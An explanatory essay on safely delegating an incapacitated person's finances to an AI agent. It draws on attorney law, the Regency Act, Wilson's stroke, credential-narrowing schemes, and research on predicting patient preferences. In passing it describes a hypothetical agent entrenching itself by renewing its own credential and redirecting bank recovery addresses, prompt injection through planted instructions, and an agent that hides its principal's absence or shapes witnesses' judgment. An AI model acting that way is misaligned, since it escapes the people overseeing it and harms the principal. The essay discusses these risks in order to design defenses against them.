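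In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets an attorney give to a charity that the person might have been expected to support, if the gift is reasonable for the size of the estate. But under sections 27 and 29, no proxy can vote for a person who lacks capacity, or consent for them to marriage, a civil partnership or sexual relations, whatever powers the document grants. These choices count only if the person concerned makes them. Permanence isn't the reason for the exclusion, since people can divorce and voters get another election. Even if an AI agent could predict Mrs Hale's vote perfectly from forty years of her letters, a ballot it filled out would not be her vote.

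Apart from such personal decisions, most of these limits fit the rule that a proxy may not entrench itself, change the succession, or make the principal's return pointless. The attorney's default power to sell a business is an exception. But the rule suits AI agents well, partly because software can entrench itself without seeking control. Suppose Mrs Hale's AI agent renews its own credential, pays its own subscription, and changes the recovery address on her bank account to a mailbox it monitors. Each step looks like routine maintenance, but together they make it very hard for anyone else to take over.

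### Turning limits into credentials

Ruth can read a list of forbidden acts, but a bank's computer needs limits it can check. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to supply them by building on OAuth 2.0, the widely used standard that can let a calendar app read someone's flight bookings. OAuth's designers wanted access to continue while the user was offline, so the standard already allows for mild absence.

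In their scheme, Mrs Hale first proves who she is to an identity provider, a service that other companies trust to vouch for people. She registers her AI agent there and signs a delegation token, a credential that links her identity to the agent's. The token can also record what the agent may do, when the permission expires, and where to check whether anyone has revoked it. When the agent contacts her bank, the bank can verify all of this before it moves any money. The token proves that she granted the authority, but not that she can still supervise the agent.

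South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from limits on resources, such as a particular account or folder. Task limits are easiest to write in ordinary language, but a model may misread them, and an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an email that trick the model into ignoring them. South and colleagues therefore want ordinary software to enforce the resource limits, with the plain-language instructions serving as guidance. An AI agent fooled by a forged invoice would then still be unable to pay it from any account the software blocks it from using.

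A language model can help write the rules. The user describes the limits in plain English, the model translates them into a form that computers can enforce, and the user checks the result. South and colleagues concede that people may miss errors in the translation and that the rules can become outdated as accounts and tasks change. Mrs Hale has to find the errors before she falls ill, so the rehearsal before signing could include a few forbidden payments to confirm that the bank refuses them.

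When an AI agent passes part of its job to another agent, such as a bookkeeping program that sorts invoices, it should pass on only part of its authority. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes two ways of deriving a narrower credential from a wider one. The agent can request the narrower one from a central server, or it can use a format such as Macaroons, which lets the holder add restrictions without contacting anyone. To restrict a Macaroon further, the holder computes a new signature from the old one and the new restriction. This calculation is practically impossible to reverse, so a bookkeeping program whose Macaroon says "invoices only" can add "until noon" but cannot remove "invoices only".

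*DelegateGuard* (2026) sets out the narrowing as a formal rule. The new grant (the child) must serve the purpose of the old grant (the parent) or a narrower one, and it may cover only kinds of data, operations and destinations that the parent covered. Each grant also has a depth, which limits how many more times the authority can be passed on, and the child's depth must be lower than the parent's. A grant with depth zero cannot be delegated, so a chain that starts at depth two has at most two further links. In the paper's example, an AI agent may summarize a contract and send the result to the user or to an internal system. It can create a helper that formats the summary for the user, but it cannot give the helper permission to send anything to an outside web address.

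*AgentCap* (2026) applies a similar rule and checks the entire chain whenever an AI agent uses a credential. If somebody has revoked any link, the credentials derived from it fail too.

Narrowing each helper's authority does not limit what the helpers can spend in total. Suppose Mrs Hale's AI agent may spend $5,000 a day and creates five helpers with the same limit. No helper has more authority than the agent, but together they could spend $25,000 a day. *Bounded Agents* (2026) identifies the underlying weakness, which is that the established protocols decide whether to issue a token without tracking what the agent has already done, even though the safety of its next action may depend on that. The remedy is for Mrs Hale's bank to keep one running total for her account, whichever program requests the money.

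A chain of credentials also preserves any mistake at its start. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that some systems rely on a model to select the initial permissions, and that cryptography only prevents later links from widening them. If the model gives the AI agent access to the firm's deeds when the agent needs only the invoices, every later check will still pass. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that researchers increasingly agree on narrowing authority at each step, but describes this as a shared intuition among a few early papers. Researchers have not settled how to describe a task precisely enough for a machine and still clearly enough for the user.

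The bank also has to accept the arrangement. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) examines who should decide whether a customer may use an AI agent in her own account. If the platform decides, users and developers invest too little, because the platform could shut them out later. If the user decides, developers may neglect risks to other people. Zhang and Xu favor protecting access for AI agents that meet a certified standard, although their results come from a theoretical model with illustrative simulations. Mrs Hale should get the bank's agreement in writing while she is well. After her stroke, she will not be able to log in and pay the nurses herself, so if the bank blocks the AI agent, Ruth will have to make every payment by hand.

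### Developers' rules for unattended work

Credentials limit what an AI agent can do, while the model's training affects what it tries to do. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company intends its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a September 2025 revision added two principles for AI agents. The model should act only within a scope of actions, subgoals and costs that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to. It should also prefer reversible steps and disclose irreversible ones. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that an AI agent is expected to fill in details missing from its instructions, while carefully controlling its effects on the world.

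The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) also requires each scope to include a shutdown timer, a deadline by which the model must either stop or obtain renewed authorization. The changes OpenAI lists for its August 2026 revision mostly concern other subjects. A shutdown timer is a sensible protection against an AI agent that everyone has forgotten, but it creates a difficulty for Mrs Hale, who cannot renew authorization after a severe stroke. The Model Spec also ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's own rules above those of developers and users. This ranking helps when instructions conflict, but not when a user has stopped giving instructions and a new one is needed.

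Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave. During long unattended tasks, Claude should avoid stalling while waiting for a person. It can look for a way to ask its question, or make its choices clear and reversible, and keep working in the meantime. It should take special care before a destructive action, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. If Claude notices that no human knows a process is still running, it may bring the work to an orderly close or seek someone's attention.

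Anthropic has a stricter rule for cases where the legitimate overseers have lost control, for instance because someone has stolen the model. Claude should then withdraw its help and become passive, without deceiving people, sabotaging their work, escaping or resisting shutdown. Mrs Hale's stroke is different because Anthropic would still oversee the model and only the user would be missing. A nephew taking over her account would be closer to the stolen-model case, but the model might be unable to tell him from her.

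These rules favor stopping, or at least pausing, when authority is in doubt. That works well for a programming task that can wait until Monday, but it could be the most harmful choice for Mrs Hale, whose nurses depend on the AI agent for their pay. She therefore has to specify what should continue when everything else stops. The documents describe intended behavior, which a model may not follow, so the bank's limits need to work even if it doesn't.

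### Mrs Hale's mandate

The following mandate, including its names and numbers, is illustrative. Mrs Hale attaches it to Ruth's power of attorney, which expressly allows Ruth to use the AI agent and to give the clinic $60,000 a year. The mandate covers what the AI agent may do once Ruth's authority has begun. A separate test determines whether it has begun.

| Part | Clause | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
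| Purpose | Pay for my care, keep my employees in work, and support the clinic. | Meeting a cost target by running down the firm |
| Permitted acts | Pay the care providers, suppliers and household bills on my list. Start the payroll. Send the clinic $2,500 on the 1st and 15th of each month. | Payments to strangers, including anyone who sends a convincing false invoice |
| Forbidden acts | Do not sell, close or borrow against the firm. Do not change my will, trusts or beneficiaries. Do not change passwords, recovery details or these instructions, copy yourself, or extend your own credential. | Entrenchment, a change in who inherits, and losses that I could not reverse if I recovered |
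| Spending caps | Spend no more than $5,000 a day and $40,000 a month across all accounts. Payroll is separate. The bank keeps the totals. | A sudden loss, a slow drain, and helpers that each spend up to the limit |
| Expiry | Stop on June 30 unless Ruth has reviewed the accounts and renewed this mandate, for a year at most. For 30 days after that date, pay only for care and wages. | An AI agent that runs for years because nobody thought to stop it |
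| Escalation | Ask Ruth before paying anyone new or signing a contract longer than three months. Ruth and my lawyer must both approve a sale or closure of the firm. | Large commitments without human judgment, and an irreversible decision by one person |
| Successors | If Ruth cannot act, ask my friend Daniel. If he cannot, ask whoever the head of my bank's trust department appoints. | A period with nobody in charge, or an AI agent that picks its own supervisor |
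| Silence | If nobody answers within 48 hours, keep paying for care, wages and existing bills. Start nothing new, and keep asking. | Both a complete halt and improvisation |

The daily cap has to apply to the combined total of the day's transfers. If the bank only refused single transfers above $5,000, an AI agent could send twenty transfers of $4,900 and spend $98,000 in a day. Even a cap on the daily total would allow too much spending over a long absence, since $5,000 a day comes to $1,825,000 a year, almost half of Mrs Hale's investments. The monthly cap limits the amount that could leave her accounts in a year to $480,000, apart from payroll.

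The caps also restrict legitimate payments. A monthly gift of $5,000 to the clinic would use up a whole day's allowance and delay any nursing bill due that day, so the mandate splits the gift into two payments. Wages for twelve people might come to $30,000 every two weeks, far above the cap, so a payroll service pays them from a list of names and amounts that only Ruth can change. If a fraudster spent $5,000 a day, the month's allowance would run out after eight days, and Ruth would have to approve the remaining care bills herself.

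If Mrs Hale wants Ruth's authority to lapse, she has to write the expiry date into Ruth's power of attorney as well. Under the uniform Act, an attorney's authority does not lapse with time unless the document sets a limit. The Act also lets a principal name successors in advance and authorize the holder of a particular office to choose more. The head of a trust department suits that task, since someone will probably still hold the post after Ruth and Daniel have died.

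Requiring two signatures to sell the firm is an example of what *Overlaying Governance* (2026) calls group delegation, in which a set number of people must authorize an action before the system permits it. The bank could enforce this requirement for the firm's accounts, but it couldn't stop Ruth from signing a contract of sale on paper, so her power of attorney has to include the same restriction.

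The silence clause has a drawback too. If the paper supplier goes bankrupt while Ruth is on a long flight, the AI agent isn't allowed to order from a new one, and the presses could stand idle for a few days. Mrs Hale could avoid this by adding two backup suppliers to the list now, while she still remembers which suppliers deliver on time.

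## Confirming that the principal is absent

Mrs Hale's mandate applies only once Ruth's authority has begun, so somebody has to decide when Mrs Hale can no longer run her own affairs. A false alarm takes control from Mrs Hale while she can still use it, and may hand it to the person who raised the alarm. A missed absence leaves the AI agent following instructions that nobody can correct. Stricter rules prevent false alarms but make missed absences more likely, so reducing both requires better evidence.

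### Three signatures out of five

Section 2 of the *Regency Act 1937* lets any three of five people declare in writing that a monarch is incapable or unavailable: the monarch's wife or husband, the Speaker of the House of Commons, the Lord Chancellor, and two senior judges, the Lord Chief Justice of England and the Master of the Rolls. To declare the monarch incapable, they must be satisfied by evidence, including that of physicians, that "infirmity of mind or body" leaves the monarch unable, for now, to do the job. To declare that the monarch is "for some definite cause not available", they also need evidence, but it need not be medical. The declaration goes to the Privy Council and to the governments of the Dominions, such as Canada. A regent then acts until a declaration made "in like manner" states that the monarch has recovered enough to resume work or has become available.

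The procedure guards mainly against false alarms. The heir, who would normally become regent, is not on the list and so has no say in whether a regency begins. The spouse has an interest, since the Act normally makes the spouse guardian of an incapable monarch, but needs two officials to agree. The requirement of a "definite cause" excludes a king who has merely lost interest in his state papers.

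Requiring three signatures instead of five also helps prevent a real absence from going undeclared, because one loyal or unreachable person cannot block the declaration. If the monarch has no spouse, three of the remaining four must sign. The Act applies the same test to a regent who falls ill. Ending a regency takes as many signatures as starting one, so a king who felt better could not resume his duties by himself, and three people could keep him out by refusing to sign.

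### Woodrow Wilson's undeclared absence

The United States had no such list when President Woodrow Wilson fell ill in 1919. The Constitution passed a president's powers to the vice president in a case of "inability", but the writer Christopher Klein notes that it didn't specify who could declare one. The only precedent was James Garfield, who lived for 79 days after a gunman shot him in 1881 and never gave up his authority.

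Wilson had his stroke on October 2. According to *Stricken Before Election*, a medical review of presidential illnesses, it paralyzed his left side and confined him to bed for several weeks, and he never recovered enough to resume his full duties. Hatfield (1997), in *Vice Presidents of the United States*, writes that Wilson's wife Edith, his doctor Cary Grayson and his secretary Joseph Tumulty at first hid the severity of the illness from the vice president, the cabinet and the public.

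Tumulty (1921), in *Woodrow Wilson as I Know Him*, recalled a private visit from the secretary of state, Robert Lansing, who read him the constitutional clause from a book and proposed calling in the vice president. Tumulty asked who would certify the disability, and Lansing suggested Tumulty or Grayson. Both refused, and Tumulty warned that they would repudiate any certificate from outside the White House circle. According to Klein, Grayson declined to sign a declaration at a cabinet meeting on October 6 and insisted that Wilson's mind was "not only clear but very active."

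Vice President Thomas Marshall learned how ill Wilson was only after two weeks, when a White House aide sent a newspaper reporter to tell him. The Grateful American Foundation adds that Marshall refused to take over unless Congress passed a resolution that the president was unable to serve. Hatfield concludes that Marshall "failed miserably". Goldstein (2016), in *Vice-presidential behavior in a disability crisis*, is more sympathetic and stresses the constraints on him. That seems fairer, because Marshall stood to gain from taking over and the people with the medical evidence would not share it. Marshall had chaired the cabinet without any constitutional crisis when Wilson sailed for the Paris peace talks in December 1918, because Wilson had announced his absence and asked Marshall to take his place.

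The government kept going, partly because the Constitution normally lets a bill become law if the president neither signs nor vetoes it within ten days. A cable from Washington in the Auckland Star's *Wilson's Illness* (1919) reported that bills were becoming law this way daily. For other business, Edith Wilson decided when officials could see her husband and summarized their papers for him. The historian Frederick Lewis Allen, quoted in The Conversation, wrote in 1931 that the country was in effect "being governed by a regency."

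Tumulty denied this, saying that Wilson never spent a whole week out of touch with the matters that needed his judgment. Tumulty was not a neutral witness, since he had promised to contradict anyone who certified that Wilson was unable to serve. But even if he was right, the arrangement was bad, because nobody outside a small, devoted group could check his account. When Republicans called in February 1920 for someone to certify the president's inability, Grayson declined to comment publicly because Edith Wilson had asked him not to. Wilson forced Lansing out and told Tumulty, "When Lansing sought to oust me, I was upon my back." Wilson remained president until his term ended in March 1921. The country had no agreed way to declare a president unable to serve until the Twenty-fifth Amendment in 1967.

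An AI agent that handles Mrs Hale's mail could unintentionally hide her absence as effectively as the White House hid Wilson's. If it answers suppliers promptly in her usual style and thanks her friends for their birthday wishes, the people most likely to notice a stroke will have no reason to call. Her instructions should therefore require the agent to sign routine messages as her assistant, and should provide for somebody to see her in person now and then.

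### What counts as incapacity

Declaring Mrs Hale incapable requires a test as well as a list of people to apply it. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* presumes that a person has capacity. To find otherwise, a court must conclude that, more likely than not, an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain prevents the person from making the decision in question at the time it has to be made. A person is unable to make a decision if they cannot understand the relevant information, cannot remember it, cannot use or weigh it, or cannot communicate their decision by any means.

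These rules strongly guard against wrongly finding that a person lacks capacity. Remembering the information for a short time can be enough. Before anyone concludes that a person cannot decide, others must take all practicable steps to help, such as using simple language or pictures. A woman who has lost her speech may still be able to choose by squeezing a hand. A foolish decision does not prove incapacity, and neither do a person's age, appearance or odd behavior on their own.

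That excludes most of what an AI agent can observe. Mrs Hale's agent knows that she is 71, that she now types slowly and sends messages at three in the morning, and that she wants to triple her gift to the clinic. Dementia could explain all of this, but so could arthritis, insomnia and a generous mood. The agent could reasonably ask Ruth to visit because of this pattern, but it should not treat the pattern as a finding. It also cannot sit with Mrs Hale and try explaining the choice another way.

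English law tests capacity one decision at a time, so a single "incapable" setting would also be wrong. An AI agent that locked Mrs Hale out of everything would take away decisions she could still make. Her mandate needs a separate setting for each kind of decision, and somebody has to update those settings as her condition changes.

### The price of waiting for proof

American law lets a principal choose a springing power of attorney, which starts when a specified event happens, instead of an immediate one. Under the uniform Act, which Colorado Code's *When Power of Attorney Effective* (2021) sets out with an official comment, she can name one or more people to determine in writing that the event has happened. If she names nobody, or the person she names cannot or will not decide, a physician or licensed psychologist can certify an impairment, and a lawyer, a judge or a suitable official,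 such as a police officer, can certify that she is missing, detained or unable to return to the country. The Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023) follows the same pattern.

Requiring certification of incapacity can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. WillMaker's *When Your Power of Attorney Takes Effect* warns that certification may take days or weeks and disrupt the signer's finances, and that medical privacy law can limit what doctors disclose. At the printing firm, a two-week delay means a missed payday. The uniform Act solves part of the problem, but only if the principal has authorized someone to determine her incapacity, in which case that person can obtain her health information and talk to her doctors.

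The comment favors powers that take effect at once. Its rationale is that anyone trustworthy enough to act after the principal has a stroke can also be trusted to hold the power beforehand. In a 2002 survey it cites, 61 percent of lawyers said their clients preferred immediate powers, 23 percent said their clients preferred springing ones, and 16 percent saw no trend. But 89 percent thought statutes should allow springing powers.

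The argument from trust works for Ruth but not for an AI agent. Ruth can keep a signed document for ten years and use good sense to decide when it is needed. An AI agent with a working credential will use its wider permissions whenever the conditions in its instructions appear to be met, even if it has misread them. Mrs Hale can therefore sensibly give Ruth some authority at once, while the bank withholds the AI agent's larger permissions until people have confirmed the absence.

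### Sealed letters and silent radios

Commanders of British missile submarines may have to establish that the prime minister is absent without asking anybody. Only the prime minister can order the launch of the country's nuclear weapons. Gower (2019), a retired rear admiral who oversaw nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, explains in *United Kingdom* that a prime minister in a crisis may nominate deputies to take the decision if the prime minister dies. According to Gower, each new prime minister also writes a letter of last resort to the commander of each submarine, with final orders in case an attack kills the deputies too and wrecks the communications system. The letter stays sealed unless the commander completes a long, multi-stage procedure to establish that such an attack may have happened.

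The procedure has to be long because little else would stop a mistake. The missiles have no lock that needs an outside code, so the submarine carries everything it needs for a launch. It also keeps radio silence to stay hidden. The commander can therefore search the airwaves for broadcasts but cannot radio out to check, according to the historian Peter Hennessy, quoted in Arms Control Wonk (2007).

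According to Forces News, one of the commander's checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. Submarines reportedly went on alert briefly in 2004 when a power cut took the station off the air for 15 minutes. If Radio 4 had been the only check, the alert could have ended very badly.

The older Polaris submarines carried two letters, according to a Cabinet Office brief for the incoming government in 1983. The commander would open the first, from the head of the fleet, if there had been an evident nuclear attack or if all British naval communications had stopped for four hours. It contained the conditions for opening the second, from the prime minister. The commander therefore had to decide whether the government still existed without knowing which orders would follow, so a liking for those orders could not influence the decision. Mrs Hale's AI agent lacks this protection because it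 has read the mandate and knows what her silence would allow it to do, so someone else should apply the test for her absence.

A new prime minister's letters replace the previous set, which stays in force until the new ones reach each submarine. In July 2026, as Andy Burnham was replacing Keir Starmer as prime minister, the Ministry of Defence confirmed that the letters on board are not kept once they are replaced, as tompashby (2026) reported in *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*. A commander therefore cannot follow the old letter by mistake after the new one arrives. An AI agent might follow outdated instructions if it can still find last year's version in an old email.

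### What a missed check-in proves

Software can test for absence more easily with an automatic check-in. Every Monday, a service asks Mrs Hale to tap a button to confirm that she is well. If she hasn't replied by Wednesday, it phones her. If she still doesn't answer, the AI agent's wider authority begins. The shutdown timer in OpenAI's Model Spec works the opposite way, ending authority when there is no reply.

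A check-in works well for absences that no relative has noticed, but a flat battery could also trigger the grant of power. So could anyone who can block the messages, or an AI agent that manages her inbox and files the Monday question as junk mail. Her bank or her lawyer should therefore run the check-in. It also tests for consciousness more than capacity, since someone with advanced dementia can still tap a button.

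A single missed check-in is weak evidence that the principal is incapable. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that Mrs Hale has a 1 in 2,000 chance of becoming incapable in any given week, in which case she always misses the check-in. In ordinary weeks she misses 2 percent of check-ins because she is traveling, busy or has lost her phone. Over 2,000 weeks, or about 38 years, she would miss one check-in through incapacity and about 40 for ordinary reasons. The chance that a given missed check-in means incapacity is therefore 1 in 41, or about 2.4 percent. An AI agent that took over after every missed check-in would do so about once a year and would nearly always be wrong.

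A second missed check-in adds less evidence of incapacity than it seems to, because a single trip to the mountains can easily cover two Mondays. If half of all ordinary misses are followed by another the next week, the chance of incapacity after two misses is only about 5 percent. If ordinary misses were independent of one another, it would be about 56 percent, enough to satisfy a more-likely-than-not test.

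Witnesses can add much more evidence. Suppose Mrs Hale names five, following the Regency Act, and a missed check-in prompts them to find out how she is. Each has a 90 percent chance of declaring her incapable if she is, and a 5 percent chance if she is well. If they judge independently, at least three will sign 99.1 percent of the time when she is incapable and 0.116 percent of the time when she is well. At least three signatures are about 856 times as likely in the first case as in the second. The odds of incapacity after the missed check-in were 1 to 40, so they become 856 to 40, a probability of about 95.5 percent.

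If all five signatories rely on the same report, such as one phone call from a hospital, their signatures provide no more evidence than that report. Such a report would say the principal is incapacitated in 90 percent of cases where she is and 5 percent of cases where she is not, so it multiplies the odds of incapacity by 18. The odds rise from 1 to 40 to 18 to 40, a probability of about 31 percent. A court that required incapacity to be more likely than not would have to reject all five signatures.

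| Rule | True incapacities it catches | False alarms it passes | Chance of incapacity after a missed check-in and a declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five signs | 99.999% | 22.6% | 10% |
| Any three of five sign | 99.1% | 0.12% | 95.5% |
| All five must sign | 59% | 0.00003% | Over 99.99% |
| Five sign on the strength of one report | 90% | 5% | 31% |

The table also shows why a majority is a good rule. If any one witness could declare her absent, most declarations would be false, and if all five had to agree, four in ten true incapacities would go undeclared. The Regency Act's threshold works well, although its five signatories might all rely on the same royal doctors, in which case the last row would describe them better than the second.

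Real witnesses are never fully independent, because people who hear that a doctor has signed are more inclined to sign too. Mrs Hale can get closer to independence by choosing people who would learn about her condition in different ways. Her doctor would examine her, a neighbor would knock on the door, her lawyer would ask her to explain a document, and her production manager would notice if she stopped making sense when discussing paper prices. Her accountant could be the fifth witness. Neither Ruth, who gains authority from the declaration, nor anyone from the clinic should be a witness.

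The AI agent is the greatest threat to the five witnesses' independence. It should tell them only that Mrs Hale has missed a check-in and ask each of them to contact her directly. If it emailed them all that she appears to have had a stroke, as the most natural design would, they would be relying on one report, written by the software whose powers they are about to expand.

### Small powers first

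The amount of proof needed depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let F be the harm from acting when Mrs Hale is well, and M the harm from failing to act when she is incapable. Acting does less harm on average once the chance that she is incapable exceeds F ÷ (F + M).

In the payroll example, again with invented figures, if the AI agent sent the wages while Mrs Hale was well and merely silent, putting right any confusion might cost $100. If she were incapable and nobody sent them, the firm might lose $10,000 as workers left. The threshold is 100 ÷ 10,100, or about 1 percent, and a single missed check-in is enough to meet it. For a sale of the firm, the threshold is about 98 percent, because selling without a capable owner's knowledge might do $1 million of harm, while delaying a justified sale by a month might cost $20,000. Three independent signatures do not meet that threshold.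 A second doctor who examined her separately, and was as reliable as the other witnesses, would raise the chance that she is incapable from 95.5 to about 99.7 percent.

The law already grades authority in a similar way. Under the Mental Capacity Act, a carer who takes reasonable steps to check whether someone has capacity, and reasonably believes they lack it, can provide care in that person's best interests and pay for it with money the person has at hand. While a court considers a dispute, people may still do what they reasonably believe is necessary to prevent a serious deterioration in the person's condition. The *Regency Act 1937* also grades authority, since the monarch can delegate to counsellors of state with only a sealed document, without a declaration by anyone.

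Under the Regency Act, the monarch's delegation ends as soon as events make a regency necessary, which could be before three people have signed the declaration. If the small powers of Mrs Hale's AI agent lapsed in the same way, her nurses would go unpaid while the witnesses were deciding. Each stage of the agent's authority should therefore continue until the next one begins.

| Evidence | What it allows |
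|---|---|
| One missed check-in | The AI agent pays for care, wages and existing bills. It holds the clinic's gift and starts nothing new. |
| Ruth has visited, or has spoken to the hospital | Ruth can approve urgent spending within the caps, such as an extra nurse or a new paper supplier. |
| Three of the five witnesses sign, one of them a doctor who has examined her | The full mandate begins under Ruth's supervision, and the clinic's payments resume. |
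| A second doctor confirms the incapacity separately and expects it to last | Ruth and the lawyer can consider selling or closing the firm. The AI agent still cannot. |

Mrs Hale could sign two powers of attorney to give these stages legal force. A narrow one would take effect at once, so that Ruth already had authority over care, wages and bills if a stroke had caused the missed check-in. A wider, springing one would take effect with the three signatures. The uniform Act lets a principal authorize more than one person to make the determination, so the document could name all five witnesses and require any three.

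If Mrs Hale had only been on a mountain and missed two check-ins, she would have come home to find her employees paid, her firm unsold and the clinic still waiting for $2,500. If she had had a stroke, her nurses would have been paid from the first day.

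## Deciding what the principal would want when the instructions are silent

Suppose that Mrs Hale has had a severe stroke, and two doctors expect her incapacity to last. A rival printer then offers $1.2 million for her firm, $300,000 more than her accountant thinks it is worth, and promises to keep all twelve employees for a year. Her mandate lets Ruth and the lawyer approve a sale together but gives no guidance on which offers to accept. The most relevant clause is about keeping her employees in work, and a one-year guarantee from a healthy company might do that better or worse than running the firm without her.

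As with the clinic's money, substituted judgment and best interests could lead Ruth to opposite decisions. If Mrs Hale was sentimental about the firm, she might have refused an offer that would pay for much better care.

### What the law asks of Ruth

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into the question of what the person would have decided in the present circumstances if they still had capacity, and the moral claim that other people ought to make the same decision. A better predictor can help answer the question, but even a perfectly accurate one cannot show that the claim is right.

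In medicine, many Western countries follow an order of priority, which *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* describes. If the patient left an advance directive, meaning written instructions about future treatment, it comes first. Without one, a surrogate (someone who decides for the patient) uses substituted judgment. Best interests applies when the surrogate knows little about what the patient would have wanted. Most American states tell surrogates to make the decision that the patient would have made, according to Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*

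England and Wales combine the two standards. Section 4 of the Mental Capacity Act makes best interests the test, but anyone applying it must consider the person's past and present wishes, any relevant statement they wrote while they had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced their decision. The decision-maker must also consider whether the person is likely to regain capacity, and when.

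For Ruth, who holds an American power of attorney, the rule is in section 114 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act. She must act in line with Mrs Hale's reasonable expectations as far as she actually knows them, and otherwise in Mrs Hale's best interest. If an AI system predicts that Mrs Hale would probably have sold, knowing that prediction is hardly the same as actually knowing what Mrs Hale expected. The safer reading is that Ruth can use the prediction to help her judge her aunt's best interest, but not as a substitute for that judgment.

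### How well people predict one another

Substituted judgment assumes that people who know a patient well can tell what the patient would choose. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) tested this assumption by reviewing 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The studies described 151 hypothetical scenarios, such as a coma with little chance of recovery. Patients chose whether they would want a treatment, and their surrogates separately predicted the choice. Across 19,526 paired responses, the surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. Surrogates picked by the patients were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

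Later evidence on whether discussing preferences in advance helps is more mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of studies involving dementia and similar conditions, found that median agreement between surrogates and patients was 71 percent, with a range from 33 to 100. The review includes a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate.

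A surrogate may predict a patient's choice accurately while knowing little about that patient. In a later study of 200 pairs, also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates predicted with 96 percent accuracy whether patients would accept a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so anyone who always guessed "yes" would have scored 97.5 percent. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused it.

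Shalowitz and colleagues made a similar comparison in their 2007 article. They wrote a rule based on surveys of the American public, which predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. The rule contains no information about the individual patient. On the scenarios where they could compare the two, it was right 78.5 percent of the time, and surrogates were right 78.4 percent of the time. (Both scores exceed 68 percent probably because these scenarios were easier.)

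*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most people's end-of-life preferences were stable, but about 30 percent changed unpredictably. Some of a surrogate's errors in predicting what a patient wants may therefore be unavoidable.

All these figures come from medical choices, mostly about staying alive, so Ruth might do better or worse on the sale of a business. The results still give her a reason to distrust her confidence. She is most likely to miss her aunt's unusual wishes, which a general rule cannot supply either.

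### Training a model on the patient

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes fine-tuning a large language model, meaning training it further, on material by or about one patient. This could include emails, health records, past treatment decisions and questionnaire answers. The system would predict which treatment the patient would choose, how they would want others to make the decision, and how certain they would be.

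Earlier proposals relied on demographic data, and critics objected that decisions about a person should rest on that person's own reasons. A personalized predictor could in principle detect when a patient disagrees with most people of her age and background. Earp and colleagues wanted it to support surrogates, ideally with the patient's permission, and they acknowledged that a model's output can sound confident when the evidence behind it is poor.

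In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that a model fine-tuned on a patient's files is unnecessary if the files contain something relevant to the decision, because the family and doctors can read it themselves. If the files contain nothing relevant, the model will fill the gap with patterns learned from other people and express them in the patient's style. Fine-tuning also strips out context, such as whether the patient was joking. Marchegiani would instead use AI to search the files and show the surrogate the patient's own statements, word for word, with their dates and sources.

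That would suit Ruth, because a search of Mrs Hale's email might find a letter turning down an earlier buyer, and Ruth could see whether Mrs Hale refused because of the price or because she disliked him. But the dilemma leaves out evidence that matters only when taken together. Mrs Hale might never have mentioned a sale, yet have kept on an ailing employee, turned down a cheaper site across town and trained two apprentices she didn't need. A person could reasonably infer something about her wishes from all of that, and perhaps a model could too.

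Other critics worry that small changes in the wording of a prompt can change a model's answer, or that patients may object to the method itself. A patient might accept a prediction based on her medical records but not one based on her old social media posts. In their reply to critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) accept several of these points but think better design can address them. They also concede that nobody can fully check a prediction about an incapacitated person. If the patient dies, she can't be asked, and if she recovers, her answer may differ from the one she would have given before.

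The full system had not been tested when they wrote in April 2026. The study closest to a trial was by a team that included two of the critics, Starke and Jox. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. The team trained one model on demographic data, another on the kind of data found in health records, and a third on richer information about personal preferences. The most accurate model was right 70.6 percent of the time, and all three were more accurate than the participants' partners.

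Language models have reached about the same level when researchers give them examples of a person's choices. For *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues generated 50 synthetic patients from real patients' answers. They showed 28 of each patient's choices between cancer treatments to GPT-4, which predicted 20 further choices with 70.5 percent accuracy. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of allocating donated kidneys, 20 examples of a person's decisions barely improved the language models' predictions. A small conventional model fitted to the same examples reached 82 percent, so the examples did contain useful information about the person.

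### Agreeing with a system one has just trained

Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) report a higher figure, 86.7 percent, in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*. They built ACPAgent, a prototype based on GPT-4o that recommends whether its user should have CPR. Fifteen people aged 41 to 68 entered their favorite activities, their goals for care, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. Each time they made their own choice, saw ACPAgent's recommendation and reasoning, and reported whether they agreed. Their comments went into the prompt for the next scenario.

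The participants accepted 65 of the 75 recommendations, which gives the 86.7 percent. In nine of those 65 cases, they had chosen the opposite before seeing the recommendation, so ACPAgent matched their first choices only 56 times (74.7 percent). The round-by-round results show that someone who knew only the majority choice in each scenario and guessed it for everyone would have been right 53 times.

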